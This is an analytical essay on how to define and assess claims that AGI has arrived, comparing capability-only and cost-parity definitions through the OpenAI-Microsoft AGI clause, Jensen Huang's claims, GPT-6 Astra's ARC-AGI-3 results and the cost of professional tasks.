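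Prices for finished work are better evidence, and they suggest that the essay's central estimate of the computation was too high. If OpenAI wasn't selling at a loss, the $13 an hour that Ord found for GPT-5 on short software tasks paid for at most 6.5 of those chips. That would mean each hour of human work took about 50,000 times less computation than the middle of the essay's brain estimate, or about 25,000 times less after allowing for GPT-5's 50% success rate.

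GPT-5 falls short of doing nearly all valuable work, and the tasks it can't do may need far more computation, especially the long ones. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 16% chance that an AGI would be cheap if somebody knew how to build one. That estimate becomes harder to defend as AI does more kinds of work for under $25 an hour.

#### Criticisms of the multiplication

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster lists many necessary steps, forgets that success at one makes the next more likely, and overlooks routes that skip a step.

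They respond that they avoided both errors, because the steps are generic and don't assume a particular algorithm, and because they raised some probabilities to account for success at earlier steps. For example, they expect people to build chip factories and power plants much faster in a world on track for AGI than they do today. They also raised their probability that war or regulation would interfere in such a world.

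This answers the charge of ignoring conditions, but the total is still very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. If every step were half as likely to fail, so that 60% became 80% and 16% became 58%, the product would be 12%, which contradicts their claim that readers will find it difficult to get above 10%. The steps also share causes. An AI that learns quickly and needs little computation would help design robots and chips, so anyone too pessimistic about that development will be too pessimistic in several rows of the table.

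Another objection is that "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" required AI to be deployed at scale by 2043, which the contest's definition did not. The robot and chip steps depend heavily on this added requirement, and together they lower the paper's probability estimate by a factor of 3.6.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) lists six winners out of 135 entries, and the essay is not among them. Schukraft adds that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, so its absence is little evidence against it. The essay's most useful feature is that readers can replace a number they disagree with and recalculate the result.

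### Writing the question

Someone who wants to know how much price matters to forecasters should ask about the same milestone in several versions. For example:

> In which year will a developer first announce an AI system that completes at least 90% of a published list of office tasks, to the standard of the median US professional in 2025, **at any cost**?

The other two versions would replace the words in bold with "for at most five times what US employers paid for the same work in 2025, adjusted for consumer prices" and "for no more than what US employers paid for the same work in 2025, adjusted for consumer prices". Cost should mean the cost per accepted result, and the rules for failed attempts and checking should be printed below the question.

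Each respondent should get only one version at first, chosen at random. AI Impacts already divides its respondents this way to compare fixed years with fixed probabilities, so adding a cost comparison would take little extra work. If the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 were split into three groups, each version would have about 570 answers. All three groups need the same instructions, date format and preceding questions, since any of these can change the answers by more than the price does.

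The survey can then ask everyone how many times as much as human labor the first successful system will cost, and by what factor that price will fall each year. Someone who answers 100 and 10 expects a lag of two years to parity, and about 1.3 years to five times human cost. If the same person had forecast AGI at any cost for 2035, a parity date of 2037 would be consistent with these answers, but 2060 would not. Unlike a single date, the answers would show whether people who give late dates expect slow progress in ability or prices that stay high.

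The form should also let people answer "never". A forecaster may think that AI will match people at some work but never do it more cheaply, as in the variation on Restrepo's model. If the form required a year, this forecaster would have to give a very late one, which would be misread as a view about AI's ability rather than its price.

The resolution criteria have to cover the case where a developer announces a success but keeps the cost secret. For the version without a price limit, an independent check of the work is enough. For the versions with a limit, the question could name an organization to estimate the cost, with a deadline of perhaps a year, and stay open if no estimate appears. Forecasters should know this rule before they answer, because they would be predicting whether a cost figure will be published as well as what it will be.

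## Judging whether a system meets the definition

A good forecasting question names its judge and its rules before anyone answers. People who announce that AGI has arrived rarely supply either, so an assessor should take five steps:

1. Fix the text. Copy out the definition word for word, with its date. If the speaker gave none, test the claim against several published definitions and report each result separately.
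2. List the capability evidence, including who ran each test, how many attempts the system had and what software surrounded the model.
3. List the cost evidence for both sides. For the AI this means the cost per accepted result, and for people it means whose pay, for which work, in which year.
4. Name who decides, and what they gain from the answer.
5. Record what is missing. If the gap could change the verdict, the verdict is "undetermined".

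The text comes first because an assessor who starts with the evidence can always find a definition that fits it.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, its commercial license covered only technology that fell short of AGI. Kahn (2026) writes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that OpenAI's nonprofit board would reportedly decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI but didn't give the board a way to measure whether a system met the definition.

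*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Accountants already measure profit, which is the attraction of such a test. But suppose an AI does $N$ tasks, customers pay $q$ for each, each costs $c$ to run, and training and other fixed costs come to $F$. Total profit is

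$$N(q - c) - F.$$

Cost parity requires $c \le w$, where $w$ is the cost of having a person do the same task. The profit formula does not include $w$, which only limits the price $q$ when the AI competes with people for the work.

Suppose an AI does an hour of bookkeeping for $5, all costs included, and a person costs $30. A seller with no competitors might charge $25 and would make $100 billion in profit after five billion hours. If competition pushed the price down to $6, the same profit would take 100 billion hours, or a year's work for about 50 million bookkeepers. The AI costs a sixth as much as a person in both cases, so under a definition that requires $100 billion in profit, competition could delay "AGI" for many years even if the system stayed the same.

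A system can also meet a $100 billion earnings threshold without reaching cost parity with human labor on any task. A chatbot could earn that much from advertising without doing anyone's job. An AI that cost ten times as much as a human scientist could earn it by discovering one drug that humans had failed to find.

OpenAI's accounts illustrate how profit and cost parity can diverge. Kahn reports that the company took in $13 billion in 2025, burned through $8 billion in cash and did not expect to break even until 2030. A company that keeps spending on its next model can lose money even while its current one does many tasks at a lower cost than people. The reported wording also requires only the *ability* to generate the profit, so somebody would have had to judge a forecast, which accountants cannot audit.

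In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Once the panel had verified one, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would expire in 2030 in any case. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to let outsiders decide.

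The announcement did not include the definition the panel would apply. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts would decide. Willison notes that in February 2026 the two companies said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, again without publishing the definition. If the contract still contained the profit test, the panel would have been checking a financial projection. If it contained the charter's wording, the panel would have had to choose between the results-only and value-for-money readings.

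The deal between OpenAI and Microsoft no longer requires anyone to judge whether a system is AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI does not mention the AGI clause, but Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that it is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the change he describes, Microsoft's loss of exclusive access, was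 already in the April terms.

The new terms remove the conflict of interest over payments, but they also remove the only known procedure that would have forced a decision on whether a system meets the definition. A contract that needs a trigger could use the cost per accepted result on a list of tasks, since an auditor can check that figure.

### A company worth a billion dollars

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, how soon AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth a billion dollars. Fridman suggested five to 20 years. According to Kahn, Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable.

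This claim at least referred to a stated definition. The evidence of capability is weak, because Kahn reports no example of an AI founding a company and growing it to that value. Later in the interview, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. The two remarks are consistent, since Nvidia was worth more than four trillion dollars, but the second shows how limited the first is. Founding one successful company requires far less capability than doing most kinds of human work.

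The definition also leaves out cost. A company's valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn, not what the AI cost to run. Suppose 100,000 agents each used $50,000 of computing to build a startup, and one startup became worth a billion dollars. The agents would have spent five billion dollars to create one billion, and they would still meet Fridman's test for AGI. Most human founders fail too, so a fair comparison would use the cost per successful company for both AI and people.

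Nvidia sells the chips that leading AI models run on, so Huang gains if customers believe him. Nobody else could judge the claim.

On September 6, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang repeated his March claim that AGI had arrived, this time without Fridman's definition. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that his post on X also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia units that had trained the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that he gave no definition, test or threshold of evidence. An assessor can reject the March claim for lack of evidence, but the September claim is too vague to judge on evidence at all.

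### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than the company's written claims. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Brockman said at the news conference that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. He also said that he personally thought "we're there", though Diario TI reports that he left the verdict to users.

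Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize ran Astra with two *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and running costs at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

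| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. More reasoning also cost less overall, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

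ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that. Business Standard gives the best argument for using the adapter score instead, which is that the adapter lets Astra remember what it has just tried, as a person would. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the Standard harness is fairer for comparing it with other models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows that a widely shared comparison mixed the two settings, setting Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the Standard harness.

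TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. A definition should therefore specify whether "the system" includes the harness. A cost condition should include it, because an employer pays for the harness as well as the model.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its games, it measures efficiency by the number of actions taken. Astra, run at maximum effort in the adapter, took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

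Efficiency looks different when measured in money. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed, or at most about $17.78 a game. Astra's run cost $18,817, so it would match that rate only if the test had at least 1,058 games. ARC Prize's post does not say how many games there were, but about 500 people took part. If each came for one session, they played about 4,500 games in total, which would be roughly four players for each of 1,058 games. That would be a small sample for the medians ARC Prize reports, so the test probably had far fewer games. With 100 games, Astra would have cost $188 a game, more than ten times as much as a person.

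So Astra probably matched people on this test without matching their cost. The result is narrow evidence of AGI under an any-cost definition, but it would not count under a human-cost definition until the price fell.

On the day of the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, which calls the ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but no proof of AGI, despite the test's name. He says nobody outside the company knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complains that enthusiasts got early access and skeptics did not. He proposes ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, none of which any AI had yet done, as far as he knew. Diario TI reports that three days later he estimated that Astra might complete one or two.

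None of these objections concerns price, so Marcus would presumably reject the claim even if Astra were free. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the next version, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has since given some support to Marcus's worry about open-ended work. It finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

### Four definitions and one model

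OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, eight days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Either could be called the strongest model. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index, a combined benchmark score, only at its maximum setting, and ties at the next setting down. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, their test of professional tasks. The table uses GPT-6.2 Astra because the GDPx result is relevant to paid work.

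| Definition | What it passes | What it fails, or what nobody has shown | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Works alone on many computer tasks | Better results than people at most paid work: not shown | Capability |
| AI Impacts survey (HLMI) | Some very hard intellectual tasks | Every task, including physical ones: fails | Capability |
| Karnofsky (jobs or wages) | Some tasks in well-paid jobs | Most jobs, or half of wages, without help: not shown | Capability, with cost still unmeasured |
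| Metaculus (first general AI) | Probably the exam and the programming problems | Assembling a model car: fails. Two-hour Turing test: not shown | Capability, since there is no cost clause |

The most detailed evidence on the charter's definition concerns the September model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows. These are scores against a marking scheme, so they don't show whether a person would have done better. GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, would be more direct evidence, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the model. On the results-only reading, it is undetermined whether the model meets the definition, though the evidence leans toward no. The value-for-money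 reading also requires the cost of the work, but without a comparison with people, we can't conclude that the model meets that reading either.

The AI Impacts wording is the easiest to apply, because a system that fails one task does not meet it. On November 22, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, after an Anthropic mathematician said he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replying that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions. Other users disputed the example of cars, since driverless taxis already carry passengers. The example of robots is enough to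 fail the definition, whatever the model costs.

The model has its best chance under Karnofsky's wages measure, because many of the best-paid workers do office work. The evidence still doesn't show it doing half of that work without help. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) collects Anthropic's figures, which put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.2 at 51.4%. If a later model did nearly all of such work, the phrase "in the same range" would start to matter, and an assessor would need cost data that nobody has gathered yet.

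Metaculus's test requires a single system to pass all four parts. A model sold as an online service would need a robot to assemble the car. Scientific American says that GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, but Metaculus requires two hours of conversation with judges who try to expose the machine. Those judges may be able to identify a model that often misreads what people want.

A cost clause does not change the verdict in any of the four rows, so for now, someone applying these definitions to a leading model can leave the argument about price for later. No row would change if Fable 5.2 were used instead.

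### What professional tasks cost

A system's capability affects its cost, because failures raise the cost of every usable result. For example, the best model scored 12% on GDPx (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark launched on November 2 with tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design.

Suppose 12% is the share of tasks a model does acceptably. By the earlier formula, an employer breaks even if an attempt costs no more than $w(p - h)$, where $w$ is the expert's cost for the task, $p$ the success rate and $h$ the checking time as a share of the time the expert would need. If a lawyer would take ten hours at $150 an hour and can check the AI's attempt in half an hour, the limit is

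$$1{,}500 \times (0.12 - 0.05) = 105$$

dollars an attempt. A 90-minute check would take 15% of the lawyer's time, more than the 12% success rate, so even a free model would lose money.

GDPx is deliberately hard, so its results are a poor guide to everyday work. An employer would also give the model only the tasks at which it usually succeeds. Kan and colleagues leave out government, real estate and insurance because they want to follow the fields where AI will have the most impact. That is sensible for investors, but it means GDPx can't test for "most economically valuable work". They also say that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. This compares the model's price with the value of the task, not with the expert's pay, so it doesn't show whether the model has reached cost parity.

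ARC Prize publishes both AI and human costs, which is rare, but only for puzzles. To calculate a cost ratio for professional work, an assessor needs the AI's cost per accepted result and what experts charged for the same tasks.

### Common errors

One error is to quote token prices as labor costs. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same list price, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Yet Mowshowitz finds that on most of OpenAI's charts, OpenAI's models reach a given score at a much lower cost than Anthropic's. The difference comes from the number of tokens used. TNW reports the same effect among OpenAI's own models, where GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but a task at maximum effort costs only 75% more.

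Counting only successful runs is a related mistake, and the selection may be disclosed in a footnote. OpenAI states that its scores are the maximum at any effort level. ARC Prize's 99.9% was the best result from 12 combinations of effort and harness, which together cost about $359,000 to run. The $18,817 is the right figure for a buyer who already knows which setting to choose. On a test of reverse engineering software, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The second figure is useful only to a buyer who can tell which answer is right and counts the cost of every attempt.

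Choosing the wrong worker can distort the result by far more. ARC Prize's testers were members of the public, but they were paid about $77 an hour before bonuses, well above ordinary pay for unskilled work, which makes AI look cheaper by comparison. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity for a tester's brain would cost about 0.067 cents a game, and suggests that this is a closer comparison with AI. That figure may suit research on the energy efficiency of thinking, but it is wrong for cost parity because no employer can hire a person for that amount. Using it lowers the human baseline about 19,000-fold.

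People also change the definition once they have seen the result. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that Musk's claim of superintelligence named no model and no specific evidence. The word had just become fashionable. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg used it in place of "AI" on their autumn earnings calls, about a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to do the same.

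Skeptics also change their criteria. Scientific American cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redefine real intelligence whenever a machine meets the old definition. This criticism does not fairly apply to ARC Prize, which said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, or to Marcus and Brundage, who wrote their list long before Astra existed.

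Published results can also change. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. One of them, Astra's hallucination rate, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI attributed such differences to normal variation between test runs, but an assessor who had recorded only the 2% would have used a number that OpenAI later withdrew. An assessor should save a dated copy of the definition and of every result. If the definition proves bad, the assessor can publish a better one beside it and report the verdict under both.
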